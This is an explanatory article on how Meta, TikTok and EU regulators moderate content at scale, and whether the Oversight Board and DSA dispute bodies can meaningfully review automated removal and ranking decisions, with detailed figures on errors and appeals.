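# Platform oversight boards and automated moderation: can periodic review constrain millions of daily decisions?

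## How platforms rank, remove and review posts

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts a social media platform allows and which it removes. On the largest platforms, software does most of this work. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, employs thousands of reviewers, but as it explained in *How technology detects violations* (2023), most of its removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post. Software also chooses which posts appear in each user's feed and in what order.

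Outsiders have had a formal role in reviewing platforms' decisions since 2020. The Oversight Board, a panel of experts that Meta funds, rules on a small selection of posts from Meta's platforms. In the European Union, users can also take a platform's decision to an independent dispute settlement body. Both review decisions after the platform has acted, and people disagree about their purpose. Some want them to choose a few revealing cases and use each to set an example. Others think every user who complains deserves a hearing. A third group wants reviewers to inspect the system that handles posts instead of ruling on individual ones.

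Platforms make two kinds of decisions about posts. A *distribution decision* is an automated choice about whom to show a post to and how prominently. The software makes this choice anew each time it assembles a feed. An *enforcement decision* is a choice to remove, demote, label or leave up a post, or to restrict an account, under the platform's rules or the law. Most public argument is about enforcement, because users notice removals.

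### Upload and the matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police, with three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed the cartoon even though it broke no rule. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board got Meta to explain how this had happened, so the case is one of the better documented examples of how a single post was handled.

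When a user uploads an image, software may first compare it with material that reviewers have already judged. The software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and looks for the same hash in a *matching bank*, a store of judged images and videos. Meta keeps separate banks for separate policies, such as hate speech or child sexual exploitation. If the image matches material that broke the rules, Meta's staff can set the software to delete the post or cover it with a warning screen. Other banks hold material that reviewers have cleared, and the software leaves matching posts up. Staff also choose whether a bank is used to check only new uploads or to search what is already on the platform.

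In January 2022, after the cartoon had been up for sixteen months, the software removed it because it matched an image that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank for criminal organisations. Facebook had recorded three views of the post by then. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type, but that safeguard failed here. The software also removed copies of the cartoon that other users had posted. Meta worked out how many posts this affected but barred the Board from publishing the number.

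Matching is the older and simpler of the two main techniques. Platforms were using some automation against copyright infringement by 2007 and acknowledged large-scale matching of child sexual abuse material from 2009, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Matching works well on exact copies and less well on near ones. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading headline about public health. A screenshot of the headline with a computer's menu bar along the top is still the same misinformation, and the software should catch it. Another version, with two words changed, is true, but the software detects almost no difference in the image. One remedy, described in the Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Common Automation Models*, is to send close matches to a human reviewer for confirmation instead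 of removing them automatically.

### Classifiers and thresholds

A bank cannot catch posts that nobody has judged before, so for those platforms use a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. According to the TSPA, the score commonly runs from 0 to 1. A hate speech classifier might give a new comment 0.83, for example. Meta trains such models partly on its reviewers' past decisions.

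At Meta, separate enforcement software uses the score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. This requires a *threshold*, the score at which the software takes a given action. If the platform removes posts at 0.95 and sends them to a reviewer at 0.80, the comment with 0.83 stays up and waits for review. Where to put the threshold is a policy choice because it depends on whether the platform would rather remove some acceptable posts or leave up some violating ones.

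Facebook's reviewers once worked through reported posts in roughly chronological order. By 2020 the company was ranking them by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm might be and how likely they were to violate the rules. Posts that the software was nearly certain about could skip human review (Facebook, 2020). A borderline post with few viewers can therefore wait a long time for review.

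One of the two possible errors is a *false positive*, an action against something that broke no rule. In October 2026 Meta's automated systems deactivated "No Kings", an Instagram account named after the protests against President Trump, on the weekend of nationwide demonstrations. The Korea Times's *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta apologised and blamed systems that react to very high frequencies of posts, shares or comments. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) includes another statement, in which the company's spokesman said that the spike was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour. By either explanation, a pattern of activity triggered the deactivation, and the content of the posts had little to do with it.

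A *false negative* is a rule-breaking post that the platform leaves up. For example, Meta left up a deepfake video of a British local politician until the Oversight Board found that it contained hate speech against refugees and that Meta had to remove it (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026).

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an invented batch of 1,000 posts, for example, 50 break the hate speech rule. At a threshold of 0.95, the software removes 20 posts, 19 of them correctly, which leaves one false positive and 31 missed violations. At 0.70, it removes 60 posts, 42 of them correctly, so it misses only 8 violations but wrongly removes 18 posts.

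*Enforcement precision* is the share of removals that were correct, so in this example it falls from 95 per cent (19 of 20) to 70 per cent (42 of 60). It does not count the rule-breaking posts that the software missed. To account for those, platforms estimate *prevalence*, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. If 5 of every 10,000 views are of hate speech, its prevalence is 0.05 per cent. Because prevalence counts views, a rule-breaking post that nobody sees adds nothing to it, but the post adds more as the ranking software shows it to more people. A platform can improve precision while prevalence gets worse, or the reverse.

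Platforms also change removal thresholds in a crisis. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its threshold for automatic removal. Its software then removed a video of a woman's kidnapping and another of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. Human moderators later restored both. A platform can make such a change without altering its written rules. The Oversight Board has pressed Meta to publish the scores at which its classifiers leave a post up, send it to a human reviewer or remove it. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, Meta has added general explanations of the technology to its website but has not fully met the request.

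Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to more advanced AI systems, each of which takes over only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods in tests. People still write policy, train and check the models, and make the most consequential decisions. Meta reports that in its own early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw real benefits, including fewer false positives, if the plans meet their goals, but cautioned that the approach carries risk.

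### Ranking and demotion

A post that passes all these checks stays on the platform, but people may never see it. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes how AI systems analyse what users do and rank posts to suit each of them. The same photograph may be at the top of one person's feed and never appear in another's. This ranking does not depend on whether the post broke a rule, and no platform tells users how high a post ranked.

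*Demotion* means showing a post to fewer people, or barring it from recommendations, without removing it. It is the "reduce" in Meta's "remove, reduce and inform" approach to enforcement. Demotion is an enforcement decision, because the platform is responding to a suspected or established breach of its policies, and also a distribution decision, because the ranking system carries it out by placing the post lower than it otherwise would each time it assembles a feed.

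Demotion is hard to challenge because authors can't easily tell when it has happened. The author of a demoted post can still open it as usual. Fewer people see it, but a post's audience also rises and falls for ordinary reasons. Unless the platform explains the drop, the author has no good way to tell whether the post was penalized or didn't interest people.

### Reports and appeals inside the platform

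Users can report a post they think breaks the rules, but a person may not read the report. If Meta's software can analyse the post, it automatically acts on the report or takes no action. Reviewers handle other reports, particularly where the technology has missed something or needs more input, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024).

Meta's cross-check programme adds rounds of review before the company removes viral posts or posts from influential accounts. The Board said in October 2026 that the No Kings accounts should have been in the programme and that this would probably have prevented the error.

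When a platform removes a post, the user who posted it can usually appeal to the platform itself, as the Colombian user did. Meta upheld the removal but changed its reason from a breach of its policy on dangerous organisations to incitement of violence. It later admitted that both findings were wrong. Meanwhile, 215 people appealed against the removal of the same image and 210 of them won. Each successful appeal covered only one copy of the cartoon, not the entry in the bank that caused the removals. The run of successful appeals had set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon out of the bank.

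Meta has said that under its new AI systems, people will make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. It has promised only that users can still appeal decisions about individual posts.

### The Oversight Board

An author who has lost the internal appeal, or a user whose report failed, may then ask the Oversight Board to review the case. After the Board selected the Colombian user's case, Meta looked at the cartoon again, decided that it was harmless and restored it about a month after its removal. Meta also reversed the remaining removals of the same image and the penalties attached to them. The Board issued its ruling later, in September 2022.

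The Board dates back to April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of wanting a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for the company. He announced concrete plans that November, as Lawfare recounts. In those years Facebook faced the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and failed to deal with hate speech during the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to the Board's own history, people inside the company acknowledged that executives should not make such decisions alone. Facebook published a charter in September 2019 and selected the first members with the help of co-chairs it had chosen. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Facebook originally planned for 40 members (*Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, 2019), but the Board reported having 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

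Meta pays the Oversight Board's members indirectly, through an irrevocable trust that funds the Board and formally appoints its members. Meta appoints the trustees, but the charter of the Oversight Board (2023) bars them from removing a member because of a ruling. The Board's independence depends as much on its funding as on its appointment rules.

The Board chooses its own cases, looking for those with the greatest potential to guide later decisions and policies. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, hears a standard case, and the whole Board sees the draft decision before publication. The Board mainly reviews individual posts, photos, videos and comments. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) exclude private messages, Marketplace listings, spam, intellectual property disputes and everything on WhatsApp. In 2026 the Board began a pilot to review decisions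 against accounts, and by June it was raising "serious questions" about due process when Meta deactivates an account, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

The Board's work comes in several forms, and only some of them bind the company. The short descriptions in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, together with the bylaws, give this picture:

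| Output | When the Board uses it | Binding on Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decision | In-depth review of a choice to remove or allow a post, with a target of 90 days from the announcement of the case | Yes, for the post |
| Summary decision | Meta has already conceded its mistake and reversed it after the Board took an interest | Yes, for the post |
| Expedited decision | Urgent real-world consequences, with a limit of 30 days | Yes, for the post |
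| Recommendation | The Board wants a change in policy or enforcement beyond the post | No, but Meta must respond publicly within 60 days |
| Policy advisory opinion | Meta asks for guidance on a policy | No, but Meta must respond publicly within 60 days |

A binding ruling from the Oversight Board requires Meta to restore or remove the post within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for "identical content with parallel context", meaning the same material used in the same way, and apply the ruling to those copies if it judges this technically and operationally feasible. Any broader measure the Board proposes, including a change to a classifier or a matching bank, is a recommendation. In September 2026 the Board ordered the removal of deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner and added nine recommendations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight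 Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. Meta had to carry out the removals but could decline the recommendations.

### The Digital Services Act

The second kind of outside review comes from a law, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, so it does not depend on a company's willingness to set it up. The DSA provides for certified dispute settlement bodies, which review platforms' decisions at a user's request but cannot make binding decisions. It also requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each restriction, including demotion, and lets the European Commission police the platforms' own procedures. In October 2025 the Commission took the view that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain why they contested a decision or to submit evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account that Meta had let users add context to their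 appeals since 2023. Meta has since promised a fuller text field and room for up to three attachments, and the Commission has made the promise binding, according to tv3.lt's Lithuanian news report *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*.

Both kinds of reviewer examine disputed decisions one at a time, whereas the platforms' software acts on every upload and ranks posts afresh for every feed. No outside body could hire enough people to check more than a tiny fraction of those decisions, so it can influence the rest only through what the platform does with its findings.

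## How many decisions are made and how few are reviewed

Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that Facebook and Instagram users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content between July and September 2025. The company removed less than 1 per cent of this content for breaking its rules and estimated that it removed less than 0.1 per cent by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeated the 0.1 per cent figure and described the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, apart from one short spike.

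### Wrong removals at Meta

If users produced 200 billion pieces of content in the quarter, the 0.1 per cent ceiling would allow 200 million wrong removals, or about 2.2 million a day. The 200 billion figure is an assumption, near the low end of what "hundreds of billions" can mean.

Meta's own estimate is well below that ceiling. The company charts its false positives on its *Cross-Policy Data* page. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative news site The Post Millennial, reported the totals for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together, that is 52.7 million, or about 573,000 a day.

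The Oversight Board issued 65 decisions in 2024. Even at the lower of the two rates, Meta wrongly removes that many pieces of content roughly every ten seconds.

### A share of content and a share of removals

An error rate below 0.1 per cent can make the system look more accurate than it is, because the rate counts mistakes as a share of all content. Nearly all of that content is material, such as birthday greetings and holiday photos, that no classifier would flag. Enforcement precision is the share of Meta's removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake.

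Both figures refer to the same mistakes. If the 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook were at most 10 per cent of all removals there, Meta removed at least 365 million items. On Instagram, 16.2 million wrong removals, at most 13 per cent of the total, imply at least 125 million removals. If Meta removed about 490 million items across both platforms, 52.7 million of them, or about one in nine, were removed wrongly. Those 52.7 million are about one in 3,800 of an assumed 200 billion posts.

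The second number, the share of all content wrongly removed, might reasonably matter to someone about to post a photo, because it gives the average chance that Meta will wrongly take a post down. People whose photos have just been removed need the first number, as do outside reviewers of removals. The share of all content is also a weak measure of progress because it falls whenever people post more harmless material, even if the software makes as many mistakes as before.

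Precision is an average across all of Meta's rules, so it can hide a high error rate under rules that Meta applies less often. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. In a hypothetical quarter with 300 million spam removals, 92 per cent of them correct, and 8 million removals for violence and incitement, 60 per cent of them correct, overall precision would be 91 per cent. That is only one percentage point below the precision for spam alone, even though two in five of the removals most likely to involve political speech were wrong.

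Meta calculates its total of false positives by measuring precision for narrower groups of removals, multiplying each group's error rate by its number of removals, and adding the results. This method is better founded than applying a single average to all removals, but the total still combines deleted ads for fake watches with deleted protest footage. Spam probably accounts for most of the total, and the Oversight Board cannot hear spam cases.

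The measurement also depends on Meta's reading of its own rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff draw samples of removed content and people label each item as a violation or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third settling disagreements, and the company reports uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval. The samples cover most enforcement actions, but not all. Sampling catches an error only if the person labelling the item recognises it as one. Meta upheld the removal of the Colombian police cartoon on appeal for a reason it later withdrew, and a labeller who reasoned the same way would have recorded the removal as correct.

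Changes in labelling can shift Meta's figures even when the platform stays the same. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, as did that of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

In the newest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), average precision was around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This looks like a real improvement on the year before for Instagram. But averages over months hide short spikes in errors. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period", and the company's announcement did not give the dates or the number of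 posts.

### How much the software decides alone

TikTok publishes more exact totals than Meta. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* reports that TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide between July and September 2025, about 0.7 per cent of everything uploaded. That implies about 29 billion uploads in the quarter. Automated systems detected and took down 186.6 million, or 91 per cent, of the removed videos. TikTok later restored 8.95 million after further review.

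In the EU the automated share is higher still. Drawing on the company's DSA report, Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the region in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If those moderators had checked every removal, each would have had to review about 28,000, or 154 a day without a day off, not counting any posts the software had left up.

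A year earlier, TikTok (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. The later total is nearly four times as high at least partly because TikTok began including comments in the second half of 2025, as the trade site Global Dating Insights noted, and people write far more comments than they upload videos. The same article reported TikTok's claim that later checks had confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions. That is higher than Meta's 91 or 92 per cent, but each company chose its own sample and applied its own rules, and Meta's figure also covers removals by people.

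Counts of removed posts leave out many other enforcement actions. TikTok removed 118.6 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta took down over 159 million scam advertisements that year. Meta also restricts posts that break a country's law but not its own rules. In a few countries, it does this automatically and in bulk. Meta reported more than 27 million of these restrictions in the second half of 2025, down from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024, mostly because of fewer automated blocks in Indonesia.

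### Appeals and outside review

Users get most of their corrections from the platforms themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), EU users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures in the two years since the law began to apply. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, almost 50 million. These include decisions to remove content, "shadow ban" it (demote it without the author's knowledge) and suspend accounts.

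Outside reviewers see far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, the DSA's dispute settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Users' 165 million internal appeals over the two years average about 41 million per half-year, or some 23,000 for each dispute that an outside body reviewed. The true ratio for those three platforms is lower, because the 165 million covers other platforms too. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) shows that this body alone received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, so a lack of demand does not fully explain the low number of reviews.

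The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* counts 558,235 appeals to the Board in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Users submitted all but eight, which Meta referred. The year's total is slightly less than the number of posts that Meta estimates it wrongly removed on an average day in the third quarter of 2025. The number of appeals against removals was a little lower than the total, since some users ask the Board to take a post down rather than to restore their own.

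From that intake the Board produced 32 standard decisions, 31 summary decisions and 2 expedited ones, or one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Meta had already conceded its mistake in the 31 summary cases, so the Board fully examined a contested choice only 34 times, or once in 16,400 appeals. It also issued one policy advisory opinion, on Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", and made 48 recommendations. The Board appears not to have published a matching count of appeals and decisions for 2025, but Turner (2026) wrote for Meta, in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, that the company had responded to a total of 326 Board recommendations by the end of 2025.

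The appeals come disproportionately from a few regions. Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33 per cent of the cases in 2024 and users in Europe 25 per cent, compared with 7 per cent from Central and South Asia and 3 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa. Bullying and harassment was the most common subject of appeals to restore content, at 22.3 per cent. The appeals the Board receives therefore differ greatly from removals as a whole, where spam is prominent.

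The table gives recent figures for each stage. Its rows cover different platforms, places and periods, so a ratio between any two is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

| Stage | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content produced | "Hundreds of billions" of pieces | Facebook and Instagram, worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Meta |
| Content removed | Under 1%; at least 490 million by the calculation above | Facebook and Instagram, worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Meta; Nightingale |
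| Content removed | 204.5 million videos, about 0.7% of uploads | TikTok, worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Lanka Business Online |
| Removed without human review | 94.1% of about 104 million | TikTok, EU, first half of 2026 | Drecksler |
| Removed by mistake | 52.7 million, by Meta's estimate | Facebook and Instagram, worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Nightingale |
| Appealed to the platform | 165 million decisions | Online platforms, EU, two years | European Commission |
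| Reversed by the platform | Almost 50 million decisions | Online platforms, EU, two years | European Commission |
| Reviewed by dispute settlement bodies | Over 1,800 disputes | Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, EU, first half of 2025 | European Commission |
| Appealed to the Oversight Board | 558,235 appeals | Facebook, Instagram and Threads, worldwide, 2024 | Oversight Board |
| Decided by the Oversight Board | 65 decisions | Facebook, Instagram and Threads, worldwide, 2024 | Oversight Board |

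### Counting from outside: the DSA Transparency Database

Nearly every figure so far comes from a platform's summary of its own work. The DSA provides a second source. When an online platform covered by the reporting duty restricts a post or an account in the EU, it must send its statement of reasons to the public DSA Transparency Database. Each entry records when the user created the content, when the platform applied its decision, the type of content, the kind of violation, what part automation played, and whether the platform considered the content illegal or only contrary to its own terms.

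In principle, a researcher can count a platform's restrictions one by one, see how many the software made alone and measure how long each one took. The entries describe decisions without reproducing the posts, so nobody can use them to check whether a removal was correct. They also leave out posts that a platform reviewed and left up.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reviews the early research on the database up to mid-2025. Researchers compared platforms' database entries with their periodic transparency reports and found that the two did not match. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their database entries showed no fully automated actions. At least one other platform had the same discrepancy.

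Definitions may explain part of this. A company might classify a removal as partly automated because a person had once judged the stored image that the post matched. But anyone relying on the database alone would have concluded that Facebook never removed a post without a human decision, which is close to the opposite of how Meta describes its operations. Readers could not learn from the public record how many decisions Facebook's software made alone.

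Many platforms' periodic reports also did not explain how the statistics were compiled, and their structure varied so much that researchers struggled to compare companies or add up their figures. Even two reports from one company can be hard to combine. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) both warn that Meta could not always separate the two services' data, so adding their figures together may count some decisions twice.

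These results predate a change in the rules. Since 1 July 2025 the European Commission has prescribed common reporting periods and a common format with machine-readable templates, and platforms published the first reports in this form in February 2026. Comparison is now easier but still takes some judgement. Maynard, who combined the reports of about twenty companies and services for the second half of 2025 into one public tool, had to add up several separate tables for each Google service. He also treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, so a total doesn't show whether a platform took no such decisions or did not count them.

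More recent studies of the database have been limited by its categories. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) used the entries to audit how platforms moderated content during an election, looking for anomalies in what they restricted and when. Such an audit could reveal an unannounced change in a removal threshold. However, platforms may label the type of content as "other" and describe it in their own words, which vary between platforms. The researchers had to examine these descriptions separately wherever a platform had used only that label.

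*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses large language models to match the database's categories with the clauses of each platform's terms and conditions. This matters because, according to the European Commission's announcement, platforms took 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not because someone had reported the content as illegal. The categories are the same for every platform in the EU, so they reveal little about which company rule a removed post had supposedly broken. Without the rule, it is hard to say whether two platforms treat similar posts alike.

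### Ranking decisions

The database includes demotions but not the ordinary ranking of permitted posts. There may be no public count of distribution decisions comparable to the counts of removals.

TikTok had 189 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2026. If half of them open the app on a given day and each sees 50 videos, the software chooses a video for someone about 4.7 billion times a day. Over the same period TikTok removed about 575,000 uploads a day in the EU, so on these assumptions the software made around 8,000 such choices for every removal. The real ratio could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out decisions not to show a viewer a video that the software had considered, which may matter most to the people who posted those videos.

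The data platforms publish about distribution covers its results. Meta publishes a list (twice a year since 2026) of the web domains whose content got the most views in Facebook's Feed. In the last quarter of 2025, the top 20 domains together accounted for about 0.3 per cent of all views, so a reviewer who inspected every post from them would have missed about 99.7 per cent of views.

Prevalence is the other public measure that reflects ranking, since it counts views. On Facebook, graphic violence that broke the rules rose from 0.15–0.16 per cent of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, an increase Meta attributes to world events. People may have uploaded more of this material, the classifiers may have missed more of it, and the ranking software may have shown the same posts to more people. Each of these would raise the published percentage,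 so an outsider cannot tell from it which occurred.

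## The case for ruling on a few chosen posts

Supporters of the Oversight Board's model think a few rulings can correct many mistakes. If a single fault produces thousands of mistakes, a reviewer who finds it through one post and gets it fixed has dealt with all of them. Supporters therefore don't think the Board should be judged by comparing its 65 decisions in 2024 with the tens of millions of posts that Meta wrongly removes in a quarter.

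### The leverage argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Many wrong decisions share one cause, such as a badly drawn rule, a classifier that misreads a type of image, or a wrong entry in a matching bank.
2. A well-chosen case exposes the cause.
3. The company then changes the rule, the classifier or the bank.
4. Automated systems repeat the correction as widely as they repeated the error.

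The Board has found causes of each kind. Meta removed the Colombian police cartoon because of a bank error, and the Oversight Board wrote in its five-year review that such errors can spread to "thousands or even millions of pieces of content". In 2021, a classifier missed the words printed over images in posts about breast cancer and removed the posts for nudity. The problem with the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", was a rule under which Meta presumed that anyone who used the word near the name of a person or group it had listed as dangerous was praising them. Meta told the Board that it removed more content because of "shaheed" than because of any other single word.

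Uncorrected mistakes can also lead to new ones. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, warn of patterns of censorship arising when systems keep learning "the wrong lessons" from repeated errors. Meta trains its classifiers partly on reviewers' decisions, so a wrong removal that nobody reverses may help train the next version.

Suppose one faulty rule causes one in every thousand of Meta's wrong removals. Meta estimated about 573,000 wrong removals a day for the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, the rule would cause some 209,000 mistakes a year. The Board would need more than 3,000 years to correct those one by one at its 2024 pace, but one ruling that got the rule changed would prevent them all. If users posted twice as much, the same ruling would prevent twice as many mistakes without any more work from the Board.

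All four premises need evidence. Meta's published totals do not sort wrong removals by cause, so they don't show how many come from a shared fault rather than an isolated misjudgement. The cases the Board finds most instructive may differ from ordinary errors, and testing that requires comparing the two. Records show whether Meta makes the changes, and the Board counts 75 per cent of its recommendations as implemented. The spread of a correction is easiest to establish for exact copies of an image, because a matching bank treats them all alike. When a rule or a classifier changes, someone has to compare what the software did before and after.

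### Choosing and investigating a case

The Oversight Board decides so few of the appeals it receives that its selection process matters a great deal. Under its bylaws, users can appeal within 15 days of Meta's final decision and explain why the Board should hear the case and how the decision could affect other people. Staff sort the appeals by type of violation and summarise candidates for a committee of at least three Board members. The committee sets the selection criteria and chooses cases by majority vote. The bylaws give importance and "precedential impact" as examples of criteria. The committee normally has up to 90 days to choose, and the full Board can overrule the committee.

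Meta can refer cases too, and the bylaws require them to be "significant and difficult". A significant case has severe or large-scale real-world effects, or matters to public debate. A difficult case has strong arguments both for removing the post and for leaving it up. The Board may refuse any referral.

Once the Board has chosen a case, Meta must hand over the post, its past decisions about the post and the reasons for them. The panel can then request more information, including how many people the post reached and examples of similar content. The similar posts are especially useful for the leverage argument because they can show whether a mistake was isolated. But Meta may decline a request if it decides that the panel doesn't reasonably need the information or that supplying it is technically infeasible. It can also refuse on grounds of legal privilege, privacy or safety. Meta therefore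 has some control over how much the Board learns about the cause of a mistake.

The Board can also consult linguists and regional specialists outside Meta, and it invites public comments. It had received more than 11,000 comments by December 2025. A commenter may know of a pattern that neither the user nor Meta has mentioned.

### From the post to its copies and its cause

A ruling can reach beyond the disputed post in two ways. The first is by applying to copies of that post. In the 2019 plan for the Oversight Board, Facebook promised to apply a decision to other copies of the same content when the Board asked it to. The Board's current bylaws require Meta to look for "identical content with parallel context" after every decision, without being asked, and to act on it where feasible.

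The rule applies only to posts that have both identical content and a parallel context. If the Board orders Meta to remove a racist image, the rule doesn't cover a copy posted by someone mocking the racists, because the context is different. Nor does it cover a redrawn version with the same message, even if its context is parallel, because the content is not identical. For similar posts like these, the bylaws state only that the Board's decisions will inform Meta when it refines its policies.

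The other way is a recommendation, which can address the cause of a mistake. In the Colombian case, the Board recommended that Meta reassess images in its banks when users keep winning appeals over them, and quickly remove those that break no rule. That could help people whose posts have nothing to do with Colombia or the police.

Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta can request a policy advisory opinion even when no post is in dispute. It can therefore get advice before extending a system to new countries, in time to avoid mistakes there.

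### The opinion on Community Notes

Meta asked for an opinion of this kind about Community Notes, the programme it announced in January 2025 to replace professional fact-checking in the United States. Users volunteer to write notes that add context to other people's posts, and they rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Meta's software uses past ratings to estimate which volunteers usually disagree, and it publishes a note only if enough of them agree that the note is helpful. A fact-checker's "false" rating can lead Meta to demote a post, but a published note doesn't.

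Meta asked the Board which countries, if any, it should leave out when expanding the programme abroad, and how to weigh the reasons against each other. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reported that the company asked the Board not to consider the product's general design or how the algorithm works. The Board accepted the request in November 2025. It questioned Meta, received 23 public comments and held two roundtables with about 30 participants.

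The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. The Board advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or protracted conflict, those with persistent obstacles to internet access and, at first, those with a history of large disinformation networks. It said Meta should hold off in countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until the company could prove that it protected contributors' privacy. It also urged caution around elections and delay where Meta could not yet handle the local languages.

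Meta asked the Board not to discuss the algorithm, but the Board did so because a country's suitability partly depends on it. The software on which Meta based its system reduces disagreement to a single dimension, which it infers from the ratings alone. An expert told the Board that this dimension might be the split between supporters and opponents of a football star, even in a country with a prominent political divide. Two groups that disagree about football might then approve a note that demeans an ethnic minority that neither belongs to.

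Meta gave the Board only high-level figures on the programme's performance, in confidence, so the Board relied mainly on research about the similar system on X. One study found that only 8.3 per cent of notes proposed on X were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. The Board acknowledged that Meta's platforms differ from X in size, users and the way posts spread, so these figures may not predict how Meta's system will perform, but they are a reason to test it.

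The Board asked Meta to show it, every six months during the initial expansion, how it was applying the criteria to each country. Meta marked this recommendation as "implementing in part" in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026. It promised to keep the Board informed and to consider the criteria, but did not commit to the six-month interval.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. Infobae's *Meta activa Notas de la Comunidad, la opción para evitar noticias falsas* (2026) reports that the public can't see the notes during the test and that professional fact-checking continues. Meta intends to launch fully in one country at a time and then phase out the fact-checkers. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026), the International Fact-Checking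 Network objected that several of the countries had the conditions the Board had warned about, citing the detention of dissidents in Nicaragua and disinformation networks in Ecuador and El Salvador.

Meta can answer that the Board wanted tests before any launch, and hiding the notes protects readers from misleading ones. But it does less for contributors, because someone in Nicaragua who signs up to write notes may be at risk from the government before anyone can read them.

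The Board's co-chairs responded by asking for a risk analysis of each country and for researchers to have access to the data. They also objected to making the future of fact-checking depend on how well the notes perform, since the two have different purposes. The opinion gave them published criteria for judging Meta's choice of countries, but no power to change that choice.

### The comparison with a court

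Paolo Carozza, a law professor and co-chair of the Board, has made the leverage argument more bluntly than the Board's own publications do. In December 2025 he told the technology newsletter Platformer (*Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*) that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on individual posts were very meaningful in themselves. He said each case was useful only if the Board linked it to wide, systemic issues.

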